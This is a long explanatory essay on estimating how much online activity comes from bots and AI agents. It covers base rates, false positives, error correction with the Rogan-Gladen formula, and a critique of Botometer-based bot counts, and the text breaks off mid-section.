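# Measuring how much online activity comes from AI agents, and why past estimates failed

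## What a percentage of AI activity means and how errors distort it

Measuring AI activity online means estimating what share of accounts, posts, text or web traffic comes from software rather than people. Researchers have been counting automated accounts on social networks for more than a decade. The spread of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has extended the question to AI agents. An agent is software in which an LLM chooses and carries out actions, such as posting or opening web pages, with little human direction of each step. Advertisers want to know whether people see their ads, and a government that wanted to oversee agents would need some idea of how many there are and where they operate.

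Published estimates have differed tenfold. Some of that gap comes from disagreement about the facts, but much of it comes from counting different things under the same name and from detection methods that can wrongly flag more accounts than they correctly identify.

### Four activities under one name

The oldest kind of automated activity is scripted automation, in which a program follows fixed rules and needs no AI. *Discovery, Retrieval, and Analysis of the 'Star Wars' Botnet in Twitter* (Echeverria and Zhou, 2017) described more than 350,000 Twitter accounts that posted only random quotations from Star Wars novels.

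A person can also post text that a model wrote. The person still decides when to post and is responsible for the account. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) studied such comments on Reddit. It ranked comments by a detector's estimate of how likely a human was to have written each one, and treated the lowest 30% as LLM-assisted. This method can be used to compare groups of comments, which was the paper's aim, but it can't measure how many comments are LLM-assisted, because the cut-off sets the share at 30% regardless of how many people used a model.

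In an LLM-driven account, the model produces most of the posts and actions, and the owner may not check in for days. From outside, such an account can be hard to distinguish from one run by a person who uses a chatbot. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), a detector for LLM-driven accounts, starts from the hypothesis that AI systems generate these accounts' tweets and that text detectors can recognize this. It therefore runs two text detectors on an account's tweets and uses the scores among its inputs. But someone who puts every tweet through a chatbot before posting would leave much the same signs in the text. Wording can help show whether AI wrote a post, but it is rather weak evidence about who runs the account.

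An agent that fetches pages for a user may have no account and publish nothing. For example, an assistant asked to compare hotel prices might open forty pages and leave a record only in the logs of the sites it visited.

Even within social media, the word "bot" has no settled meaning. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts any account that is totally or partially automated. *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) counts only fully automated ones. A newspaper account that posts headlines automatically but has an editor answer replies is a bot under the first definition but not the second, so the true share of bots depends on the definition, even without measurement error.

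### Units and denominators

A percentage also needs a unit (accounts, posts, views, page requests) and a denominator, the total it is a share of. An invented social network has 10,000 registered accounts, 200 of which belong to agents. On a given day, all 200 agents and 3,800 of the humans are active. Each agent posts 20 times, and each active human posts once. Each agent post gets 5 views, while each human post gets 100.

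| Unit | Agents | Total | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | 200 | 10,000 | 2% |
| Accounts active that day | 200 | 4,000 | 5% |
| Posts that day | 4,000 | 7,800 | 51% |
| Views of those posts | 20,000 | 400,000 | 5% |

All four shares are correct, so a journalist could accurately write that AI produces half the posts on the network, and the company could accurately reply that agents are 2% of its accounts.

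Real figures diverge in the same way. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) cites estimates that 9–15% of Twitter users were bots, and interaction data in which bots started about a fifth of the exchanges. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser list studies that all used the same classifier, Botometer, but reported bot shares ranging from 9.9% of the followers of German party accounts to two-thirds of tweets linking to popular websites. Twitter's own disputed figure of 5% referred to yet another population, daily users who could see advertising.

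*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful recent estimate for web text. About 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The denominator is pages with at least 500 characters of text that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, captured successfully. These made up 58% of its captures over the years studied. The estimate includes old pages that still existed in August, so the share among newly published pages should be higher. The share of what people read is probably lower. The most heavily linked sites hold about 4% of the pages, but someone following links at random would spend 30% of their time there. AI text appears on 11.6% of those sites' pages, compared with 27.5% in the least linked tier. The estimate doesn't count agents, since a person may have written a page with a chatbot's help.

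Traffic is the easiest unit to misread. Mitchell (2026), in *Bots Now Outnumber Humans Online. Here's What That Means*, used a traffic figure from Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, to claim that bots outnumber "real human users", although the same article explains that one request to an assistant can set off hundreds of page loads. Suppose 1,000 people each open 20 pages in a day, and 100 of them also give an assistant a task for which it loads 300 pages. Agents then account for 30,000 of the 50,000 page loads, or 60%, all on behalf of those 100 people.

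### Why a good detector can be wrong three times out of four

Nobody can inspect millions of accounts by hand, so most counts rely on software to classify accounts, and that software makes mistakes. Measuring those mistakes requires ground truth, which is reliable knowledge of which accounts are automated. The base rate is the true share of agents in the population. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of agents that the software flags. Specificity is the share of humans that it leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are agents.

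Suppose 2% of 10,000 accounts are agents, and a method has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It catches 160 of the 200 agents. It also flags 5% of the 9,800 humans, or 490 people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Humans | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The method flags 650 accounts, or 6.5%, more than three times the true share. Only 160 of those accounts are agents, so its precision is about a quarter. Because agents have a low base rate, with 49 humans for every agent, wrongly flagging 5% of humans produces more flags than correctly flagging 80% of agents.

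The problem doesn't show up in a test set with many bots. The final test of *MAG-Bot* (2026), a bot detector, used 421 bots and 164 humans. On that mix, the method in the example would have a precision of 98%, with the same sensitivity and specificity. At the other extreme, *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) cites a team that checked 500 Twitter accounts by hand and found no bots, although Botometer had flagged 29 of them.

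### Correcting the flagged share

If the error rates are known, simple algebra can take them out again. Epidemiologists face the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and their standard correction is a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the fact that every flag is either a caught case or a false alarm:

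flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms that contain the true share gives

flagged share = true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and so

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75, or 2%. The correction recovers the right total but doesn't show which accounts are agents. A platform that suspended all 650 flagged accounts would still suspend 490 people.

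The size of the correction depends on how common the thing being measured is. With these error rates, false alarms and misses cancel out when the true share is 20%. The flagged share is too high when the true share is below 20% and too low when it is above. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a survey of security flaws in add-on packages for AI agents, used a classifier with nearly the same error rates. It caught 82.5% of flawed packages and correctly cleared 94.2% of the others. The classifier flagged 26.1% of packages, and correcting for its errors raised that only to 26.5%.

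Rare things are another matter, because then the answer hangs on the specificity. Keep the true share at 2% and the sensitivity at 80%, and let the analyst go on assuming a specificity of 95% when the real one is slightly different:

| Real specificity | Flagged share | "Corrected" share |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 8.46% | 4.6% |
| 95% | 6.50% | 2.0% |
| 97% | 4.54% | −0.6% |

An error of two percentage points in the false positive rate more than doubles the estimate in one direction and makes it negative in the other. Errors in sensitivity matter far less here. If the method really caught only 60% of agents, the corrected share would be 1.5%.

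Edwards and colleagues treat a negative estimate as a warning that the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed share, which can happen when the rates come from an unsuitable group. Some researchers replace the negative estimate with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did for a classifier that judged whether two review comments were similar. This is convenient, but a reader who sees 0% will take it as a finding that what was being measured is absent.

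An early survey of COVID-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, shows how this happens even with a very good test. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* gives 99.5% as the best estimate of the test's specificity, with a plausible range of 98.8% to 99.8%. So between 0.2% and 1.2% of uninfected people would test positive, in a county where perhaps 1% to 3% had been infected. The survey's estimate of the infected share was 1.2% before the sample was weighted to match the county's population and 2.8% after. One reanalysis gave a range of 0% to 2.1%, and another gave 0.27% to 3.21%. None of the bot detectors in the cases above has a specificity close to 99.5%.

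When the formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is zero, the method flags agents and humans at the same rate, so its output holds no information about the true share. When the denominator is close to zero, dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this for LLMs that grade other models' answers. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for two models that the grader judged with different accuracy, the corrected comparison could be further from the truth than the raw one, and in a real test it favored the wrong model. Using a single pair of error rates to compare two platforms, or the same platform in two years, carries the same risk.

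If the method flags nothing, there is also no count to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a batch of conversations with a commercial AI agent in which an automated checker flagged no faults, although the checker was known to miss most faults. Similarly, if a platform's detector finds hardly any agents, the platform may have very few, or the detector may be missing them.

One way to deal with rarity is to raise the base rate before classifying. In *Counting the Uncounted*, Rafe and Das (2026) estimated how many of about 5 million Texas police crash reports mentioned a pregnant person. Running a classifier with 99% specificity on all of them would have produced some 50,000 false alarms for what turned out to be around 5,500 real cases. They instead started with a keyword search, which left 6,840 candidates, and their classifier confirmed 5,333 of these. They then ran the classifier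 on about half a million of the remaining reports to estimate how many cases the search had missed. This works because a report that mentions a pregnancy has to use one of a few words, whereas no such keyword identifies agents that imitate people.

### Sampling error and classification error

The margin of error usually reported with a survey can be badly misleading for counts of bots, because it normally covers only sampling error, meaning chance differences in which accounts are sampled. In the worked example, if the error rates are exactly right, a random sample of 10,000 accounts gives a corrected share within about 0.6 percentage points of the truth 19 times out of 20. With a sample of a million, that margin falls to 0.06 points.

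A larger sample does not reduce classification error. If the real specificity is 93% and the analyst assumes 95%, a million accounts give a precise but wrong estimate of 4.6%. The error rates are also estimates, based on a validation set of accounts known to be human or AI. Suppose the 95% comes from a check on 500 known humans. By Edwards and colleagues' variance formula, this alone adds about 2.5 points of uncertainty on either side of an estimate of 2%. Reducing that to half a point would take roughly 12,500 known humans. Their example is a rapid HIV test that came back positive for 5.3% of 225 pregnant women. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but the specificity rests on only 32 people without HIV, and the standard error is 3.7 points, larger than the estimate.

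The validation labels can also be wrong. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, used a model to sort the posts by purpose and corrected the totals against human labels. The corrected share of educational posts was 19.5% with the agreed labels, 12.7% with the first annotator's labels alone and 24.0% with the second's. Cresci and colleagues point out that bot annotators similarly disagree over partly automated accounts, although judging whether an account is a bot is perhaps a less vague task than judging whether a post is educational. They add that labelling these accounts as human inflates the number of false alarms counted against a detector built to catch them.

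### Error rates that do not carry over

All of this assumes that a method makes mistakes at the same rate on the platform as it did in the test. Medical researchers call the failure of that assumption the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the example of a pregnancy test tried out at an antenatal clinic, where most women are either well into pregnancy or not pregnant. The test will seem more accurate there than in the wider community, which includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy. In another example, a test for bacterial infection has 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity when hospital patients with clear infections are compared with patients from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 92%. At a base rate of 10%, that lowers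 its precision from 78% to 50%.

Tests of bot detection tend to include accounts that are easy to label, such as celebrities and bots that announce their automation, and to leave out the doubtful cases. A random sample of all bots would solve this, but Cresci and colleagues consider drawing one close to impossible because the operators of undiscovered bots work to stay hidden.

A text detector's error rates also depend on the length of the passage, and many social media posts are shorter than 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) set the threshold of a detector called Binoculars so that it should wrongly flag 5% of 200-token human passages. At the same threshold, it flagged 29% of 10-token human passages. The detector's score is an average over tokens, which varies more when there are fewer tokens, so more human passages cross the threshold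 by chance. A simpler detector flagged fewer short human passages, 1%, but caught almost no machine text. Error rates also varied with subject matter. A single threshold for 50-token passages wrongly flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia text and 0.8% of news.

Visokay and colleagues tried to address the problem by estimating separate error rates for different languages, kinds of site and lengths of text. They also used pages from before 2022 as ground truth. Very little on the web was AI-written then, so nearly everything a detector flags on those pages is a false alarm. Their estimate for English-only pages is 32.8% in August 2026. Chavda and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran one of the same two detectors on English-language pages from the same archive in July and reported the share it flagged, 10%, without correcting for errors. Some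 of the gap may come from how each team classified AI-edited text, but it is hard to say how much.

*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) explains what an analyst must assume when applying a black-box classifier, which outsiders can use but not inspect, to a new dataset without fresh labels. The analyst first labels a sample from one dataset by hand and learns how the classifier's scores relate to the truth there. Some part of that relationship must then be assumed to hold in the new dataset. One option is to assume that the scores of bots and of humans are each distributed as before, while the proportions of bots and humans change. The Rogan-Gladen correction does this by holding sensitivity and specificity fixed. The alternative is to assume that an account with a given score, say 0.8, has the same chance of being a bot as before.

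In one of Wu and Resnick's simulations, with a weak classifier and a true share of 60%, the right assumption gave an estimate of 60.5% and the wrong one gave 23.9%. With a strong classifier, the wrong assumption still gave 52.6%, which is a strong reason to build better detectors even when only the total matters. They then estimated the share of toxic comments on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube for every week of 2022. The choice of assumption "dwarfed" the sampling error, and towards the end of the year it determined whether Twitter or Reddit came out as more toxic. The classifier itself also changed in May, and scores fell for many comments.

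They conclude that estimating a share with a classifier trained on other data is safe only if someone labels some of the new data by hand. Where the right assumption is unclear, they suggest running two independent classifiers and preferring the assumption under which the two agree. For bots, the first assumption seems natural, since being automated shapes how an account behaves. But it holds only while bots behave as they did when they were last labelled, and their operators have good reason to change that behaviour.

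## Botometer and the studies that counted bots with it

Most academic counts of Twitter bots before 2023 relied on one tool, Botometer. Researchers at Indiana University launched it in May 2014 under the name BotOrNot. Anyone could enter an account name on its website and get a bot score, and researchers could submit long lists of accounts through an API. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, found 250.8 million queries about 99.2 million accounts in the tool's logs from September 2020 to June 2023. About 2% of users checked accounts in bulk, and they sent 97.5% of those queries.

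### From an account to a score

Botometer computed more than 1,000 numbers, called features, from an account's 200 most recent tweets and from recent tweets that mentioned it. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) lists 1,150 features in six groups: the profile (such as the account's age or the digits in its name), the people it interacts with, the network of retweets and mentions around it, the timing of its posts, their wording and their emotional tone.

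A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, then classified the account. Each tree sorts accounts through a series of questions about their features, and the program builds the trees from accounts already labeled as bot or human. Varol and colleagues used 100 trees, and an account's score was the share of trees that classified it as a bot, so an account that 30 trees classified as a bot scored 0.3.

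*Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots*, by Botometer's developers, Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019), reports that people commonly misread a score of 0.3 as a 30% chance that the account is a bot, or as an account that is 30% automated. In version 3, released in May 2018, the developers rescaled the score so that about 30% of the training accounts with a score of 0.3 were bots. A score of 0.3 still did not mean a 30% chance for an account on Twitter, because roughly half of the training accounts were bots and the developers believed that bots were much rarer on Twitter itself. They therefore added a second number, the complete automation probability (CAP), which assumes a base rate of 15%. Despite its name, CAP estimates the chance that an account is a bot at all, even a partly automated one.

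The CAP follows from Bayes' rule, which can be written in terms of odds:

odds that the account is a bot = (0.15 / 0.85) × (frequency of this score among bots / frequency of this score among humans)

If a score is equally common among bots and humans, it carries no information, and the CAP is 15%, the assumed share of bots. For the CAP to reach 50%, the score must be 5.7 times as common among bots as among humans. A classifier that couldn't distinguish bots from humans would give every account on every platform a CAP of 15%, and averaging the results would seem to confirm the assumption.

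Even the developers' own guide, *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), mixes up these quantities. In one example, 90% of accounts above a certain score are bots, and the guide calls the other 10% the false positive rate. That 10% is the share of flagged accounts that are human, whereas the false positive rate is the share of human accounts that the tool flags, which could be far lower. In that case, a researcher who put 10% into the correction formula would get a badly wrong answer.

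### Where the 15% came from

The 15% was itself a Botometer result. Varol and colleagues scored about 14 million accounts that tweeted in English and had posted at least 90 times in three months, starting in October 2015. They trained one version of the classifier on bots that an earlier team had caught with honeypots, accounts that posted meaningless messages in the expectation that only bots would follow them. With this version, they estimated that 9% of accounts were bots. They trained another version on 3,000 accounts labelled by eye with the help of four volunteers, who saw examples but had no precise instructions. Pairs of annotators agreed on 75% of accounts. With this second version, the estimate rose to as much as 15%.

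The published range of 9–15% reflects the difference between training sets and does not allow for the classifier's errors. On their labelled accounts, Varol and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 15% and a false negative rate of 11%. At those rates, the correction formula reduces a flagged share of 15% to zero, because false positives alone would account for all of it.

This is poor evidence that Twitter had no bots. The annotators' sample had equal numbers of accounts from each tenth of the score range, so human accounts with borderline scores probably made up a far larger share of it than of Twitter as a whole. When the team weighted the sample to match the 14 million accounts, it estimated that the honeypot-trained classifier was 86% accurate. At that rate, the classifier still misjudged about one account in seven, roughly as many accounts as the study counted as bots.

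The figure nonetheless became standard. Yang and colleagues built it into the CAP and said an informed estimate was the best they could do. Ferrara, a co-author of the 2017 study, later surveyed published estimates in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) and found an average of about 12.5%, plus or minus two points. At least two of the surveyed studies had used Botometer, and averaging would not remove any error they shared.

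### Three thresholds

To turn Botometer scores into a count, researchers pick a threshold and treat every account above it as a bot. The most widely quoted result used a threshold of 0.43 and comes from *Bots in the Twittersphere*, a Pew Research Center report by Wojcik, Messing and colleagues (2018). They examined 1.2 million tweets from the summer of 2017 that linked to 2,315 popular websites, and estimated that suspected bots had posted 66% of the links. Pew's *Q&A* on the study explains that the team labelled some of the accounts by hand and chose the threshold that gave the fewest errors. This was more care than most studies took. The team also removed verified accounts classified as bots, to see whether busy news organisations were driving the result, and the percentage hardly changed.

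However, the 66% is a share of links, so accounts that post more links count for more, and Varol and colleagues had found that Botometer tended to mistake unusually active people for bots. A fairly small number of mistakes could therefore change the figure a lot. The 500 most active suspected bots, few enough to check by hand, posted 22% of all links to popular news sites.

Keller and Klinger (2019), in *Social bots in election campaigns*, applied a much stricter threshold, 0.76, to the followers of seven German parties and reported that the share of bots rose from 7.1% before the 2017 election campaign to 9.9% during it. Other studies applied a threshold to the CAP. *Experts and authorities receive disproportionate attention on Twitter during the COVID-19 crisis* (2020) counted accounts with a CAP above 0.25 as bots. These made up 3.3% of a sample of 5,000, and the paper concluded that bots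 had little influence on its results. An account with a CAP of 0.25 is, by Botometer's estimate, three times as likely to be human as automated.

### What Botometer did with known accounts

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested version 3 of Botometer on accounts, most of them obviously human or obviously bots. Their five datasets covered members of the German parliament, members of the US Congress, 928 openly labelled bots, 27 German-language bots, and 2,161 accounts that Botometer's developers had labelled and used to train it. They requested a score for each account every day from March to June 2019 and obtained usable data on 4,134 accounts.

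Developers of classifiers usually report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human. Botometer's AUC was 0.85 for all the accounts, 0.93 for the US politicians and the labelled bots, and 0.77 for the German politicians and the same bots. The AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so a classifier with a respectable AUC can still produce a very poor count. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser resampled their data to contain 15% bots to see what a study would find. At a threshold of 0.76, precision was 0.59 and recall was 0.2.

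Suppose a study with those error rates examines 100,000 accounts, of which 15,000 are bots. It would flag 3,000 of the bots. Since 59% of the flagged accounts are bots, it would also flag about 2,085 humans. The study would report that 5.1% of the accounts are bots, about a third of the true 15%.

The German results were worse. With the German politicians as the humans, precision fell to 0.24 and recall to 0.1, so three out of four flagged accounts were politicians, and nine out of ten bots escaped. These figures imply that the tool flagged 2.5% of humans in the full data and 5.6% of the German politicians. From that one can work out what a study would report for other true shares:

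| True share of bots | Reported share, all datasets | Reported share, German politicians and bots |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 3.3% | 5.8% |
| 15% | 5.1% | 6.3% |
| 30% | 7.7% | 6.9% |
| 50% | 11.2% | 7.8% |

In the last column, the reported share barely changes with the number of bots. Going from no bots to half of all accounts moves it by about two points. The correction formula can't produce a reliable estimate from such a count, because it divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is only 0.04 here. It would turn Keller and Klinger's 7.1% into 34% and their 9.9% into 98%, and neither result is credible. These error rates may not apply to party followers, who are not politicians, but in that case the correct rates are unknown.

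At a CAP threshold of 0.25, Botometer had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.29 in the full data, which implies that it flagged about 4% of humans. The COVID-19 study flagged a smaller share of its accounts, 3.3%, so its result is compatible with a sample free of bots. But because the threshold misses most bots, the result is weak support for the claim that bots didn't matter.

The scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27.2% of the labelled bots scored above 0.76 on at least one day and below it on another, as did 7.4% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the US politicians. Some change is expected, since each new tweet replaces an old one among the 200 that the tool examines, and *Botometer 101* warns that a score describes an account only at the moment of the query. These changes are a serious problem for anyone who publishes a list of bots or tries to reproduce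 one, but they matter less for a count, because accounts whose scores rise can offset accounts whose scores fall.

Botometer's developers objected that some of the German politicians might really have automated part of their activity. Among the 27 politicians who scored above 0.76, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found one who had, by having her Facebook posts automatically copied to Twitter. Most of the others had hardly tweeted. A fairer objection is that bots that announce themselves may behave differently from bots that pretend to be people, so the recall of 0.2 is weak evidence of how well Botometer detects covert ones. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser expected covert bots to be harder to find.

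### What the flagged accounts turned out to be

Gallwitz and Kreil's *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* first looks at how Botometer scored members of Congress, who are known to be human. In April 2018, 47% of those on Twitter scored above 0.5, the most common threshold for calling an account a bot. In May 2019, only 0.4% did. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the developers had meanwhile added these politicians to the training data as examples of humans. Version 3 also came out between the two tests. It rescaled the scores and added 5,970 celebrity accounts to the training data, all labelled human, and these changes could also explain the drop. Whatever the cause, the drop reflects changes to Botometer rather than less automation by members of Congress. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's good results for US politicians also date from the spring of 2019, and may overstate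 the tool's accuracy for the same reason.

Botometer mislabeled other groups of humans as bots more often that May. Kreil (2019) lists false positive rates of 12% for Nobel laureates, 17.7% for Reuters journalists and 35.9% for staff of the German news agency dpa. The tool also missed 60.7% of a collection of known bots.

They then repeated Keller and Klinger's study. In May 2019 they collected 521,991 followers of the same seven parties who had tweeted at least once, and they applied the same threshold of 0.76. They classified 51.8% of the followers as bots, compared with 9.9% in the original study. They saw no reason to think that the followers had changed much in 20 months.

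But the tool had changed between the two studies. Keller and Klinger collected their data in 2017, when version 2 was in use, and its raw scores clustered in the middle of the range. Version 3 rescaled the scores and spread them out, so accounts could probably reach 0.76 much more easily in 2019. *Botometer 101* says that results from different versions are usually not comparable. The replication therefore shows that "a threshold of 0.76" doesn't describe a method another team can repeat, and that a fivefold rise in bots could appear with no change on the platform, but not that Keller and Klinger miscounted.

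Gallwitz and Kreil ranked the 270,572 accounts the tool had flagged as bots by score and examined every 2,500th, 109 in all. They read each account's tweets and interactions, checked the timing of its posts and the software used to send them, and judged that none of the 109 was a bot. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, and others had been silent for months or years. One belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017 and never got an answer. Kreil found that a new account with a single tweet reliably received a high bot score.

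Dormant accounts also explain why the tool did much worse here than in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test, which used the same version in the same months. At a threshold of 0.76, it flagged about one in twenty German politicians but more than half of the parties' followers. Researchers who used the error rate for politicians to correct a count of followers would have concluded that most of the followers were bots.

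Gallwitz and Kreil avoided the problem in a second check, which used accounts from a study of vaccine information. The study had scored 5.1 million accounts that tweeted on the subject and counted about 198,000 as bots, using a threshold of 0.5. The researchers shared their list of these accounts, which Gallwitz and Kreil say was unusual. Of 132 accounts drawn from the list, 11 no longer existed. Among the other 121, Gallwitz and Kreil found 116 humans and organisations with no sign of automation, including a pediatrician in California and a former director at the World Health Organization. The remaining five used some automation for harmless purposes, such as posting job openings.

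Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that the best guess for the number of social bots following the German parties is zero, but their sample can't support that. They found no bots among the 109 flagged accounts they checked. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to 2.7% of flagged accounts could still be bots, which is around 7,300 accounts, or 1.4% of the followers. They also checked no accounts below the threshold, where many real bots would be, judging by Kreil's own tests.

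### Does choosing a threshold assume the answer?

Gallwitz and Kreil also object to the whole procedure on theoretical grounds. A classifier that makes as few errors as possible should call an account a bot when

share of bots × probability of these features in a bot > share of humans × probability of these features in a human

Moving the threshold has the same effect in this rule as changing the share of bots, which is what the study is trying to measure. Researchers who expect more bots will choose a lower threshold and therefore find more. Gallwitz and Kreil call this circular reasoning.

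The correction formula gives a way to test the argument. Take an invented classifier with two possible thresholds, and a platform where 5% of accounts are bots:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% |
| Specificity | 80% | 98% |
| Accuracy on a test set with half bots | 85% | 74% |
| Accuracy on the platform | 80.5% | 95.6% |
| Flagged share on the platform | 23.5% | 4.4% |
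| Corrected share | 5% | 5% |

Much of the argument holds up. The best threshold depends on the share of bots, and the raw count ranges from 4.4% to 23.5% depending on the threshold chosen. The example also shows how researchers can build in an expected share of bots without intending to. A researcher who picks the more accurate threshold on a test set with half bots will choose the low one and then report almost five times the true number of bots. Varol and colleagues chose their thresholds by accuracy on labelled data with a much higher share of bots than they found on Twitter. Pew's team labelled accounts from its own study, which avoids the problem if those accounts were typical.

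The last row avoids the circularity because sensitivity describes only the bots and specificity only the humans, so both can be measured without knowing how many of each there are. With the right error rates, either threshold gives 5%. A poor threshold then makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

The argument therefore holds against raw counts, which the Pew, German and COVID-19 studies reported. In their formal statement, Gallwitz and Kreil limit it to counts that nobody has validated. They also write that there is little hope that tools like Botometer have any value for estimating prevalence, but that doesn't follow from the argument. Still, correcting a raw count is harder than the algebra suggests, because measuring sensitivity on the population under study means finding the bots that the tool missed. If these are rare, somebody has to read thousands of unflagged accounts to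 find a few dozen. Pew's team labeled a subset of its own accounts and used the labels to choose its threshold. Gallwitz and Kreil read only flagged accounts, so they couldn't find the bots that the tool missed.

Thresholds can mislead even when researchers only want to compare groups. For a demonstration in *Botometer 101*, the developers collected tweets about two cryptocurrencies and about Apple shares. At a threshold of 0.5, likely bots posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets than of the Apple tweets. At 0.7, the result reversed, because many cryptocurrency accounts scored around 0.6, while more of the Apple accounts scored near 1. The developers advise researchers to label some of their own accounts and use those to set the threshold or, if they can't, to try several thresholds. Trying several would show whether a result depends on the threshold, but wouldn't show which result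 is right.

They also recommend comparing whole distributions of scores. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise against using the distributions to judge how common bots are, because in their data they differed even between all-human groups.

### The reply to Gallwitz and Kreil

Cresci and colleagues, including Yang and Menczer, who had helped build Botometer, responded at length in the 2025 version of their paper. They made four main criticisms, most of which can be tested against the published details of the hand checks.

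One objection to Gallwitz and Kreil's results is that they judged Botometer by a definition of "bot" it doesn't use. Botometer is designed to detect accounts with any automation, whereas they looked for malicious accounts posing as people. The objection is fair in principle, but applying Botometer's definition changes the results very little. In the vaccine sample, all five partly automated accounts would become correct detections, raising precision from zero to 4%. In the German sample, Gallwitz and Kreil describe at least eight accounts that had cross-posted from other platforms or sent tweets through a game. If all eight count as bots, about nine in ten flagged accounts are still human.

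Cresci and colleagues also complain of shifting labels. In their reading, Gallwitz and Kreil treated automatic news feeds and cross-posting accounts as human, and either ignored suspended accounts or counted them as human. The objection about suspended accounts is serious, because Twitter suspended bots, and a check that covers only surviving accounts will tend to miss them. Even if all 11 missing accounts in the vaccine sample were bots, along with the five partly automated ones, the total would be only 16 out of 132, or 12%. Cresci and colleagues recommend that several independent annotators work from a published rubric. Gallwitz and Kreil did not do this, but they published their list of accounts with comments, so others could dispute individual labels.

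The third criticism is that public figures are a poor test because they don't resemble ordinary users and staff often run their accounts. That is a good reason to set aside the 47% figure for Congress and the results for Nobel laureates and journalists. The criticism doesn't apply to the two hand checks, which examined the same kinds of accounts that published studies had counted.

The reply's last objection is that Gallwitz and Kreil condemn all research on social bots after examining one tool, and it is clearly right. Other methods look for groups of accounts that act together, and Cresci and colleagues cite cases in which platforms removed networks that researchers had identified. But a method that finds some real bots can't necessarily measure what share of accounts are bots, so these successes don't support the estimated percentages.

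The two sides agree more about how to count bots than their tone suggests. Cresci and colleagues tell researchers to check a sample of the tool's output by hand, report how results change with the threshold, and share the accounts and scores. The Pew team did some of this. Among the studies whose flagged accounts other people later examined, no bot percentage has held up. It also hasn't been established that bots on Twitter were few or imaginary. Gallwitz and Kreil hand-checked only flagged accounts. Another team found no bots in a random sample of 500, but the sample came from a single debate, about mask-wearing during the pandemic.

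### After Twitter closed its data

In 2023 Twitter, now called X, ended free access to its data for researchers, and Botometer could no longer fetch tweets. Elmas found that checks by ordinary users fell from about 520 a day in June to zero by early July.

The tool came back in 2024 as Botometer X, which is essentially an archive of old scores. According to the documentation for the *botometer* package from OSoMe, the Indiana University observatory that runs the tool, the scores were calculated from data collected before June 2023. They come from BotometerLite, a simpler model that uses only an account's profile information, not the content of its tweets. The archived scores therefore can't be used to reproduce the studies described here, and accounts opened since June 2023 have no score.

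The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers data on reasonable request, but Cresci and colleagues say the resulting programmes are far more limited than the old access and have an opaque application process. According to the catalogue entry for Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api*, users can still calculate new scores if they supply the data themselves.

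## Why bot detectors scored well on their own test data

Botometer's developers trained it on labelled collections of Twitter accounts. Other research groups trained and tested their own detectors on accounts from the same collections, and often reported almost perfect scores. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) examined how meaningful those scores were. It reviewed 28 datasets, some containing only bots, some only humans and some both, and reported experiments on eleven that contained both. It identified 58 papers that had used at least one of the datasets.

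### How the accounts got their labels

Researchers mostly collected accounts that were easy to find. Some bought fake followers from online sellers and labelled them as bots. In the yang-2013 dataset, an account counted as a bot if it had tweeted links from public blacklists, and as human if it turned up in the same search but hadn't. Researchers also used verified celebrities as examples of humans and took examples of bots from a public list of self-declared bots. For most of the datasets, though, researchers or paid workers looked at each account and decided whether it was a bot.

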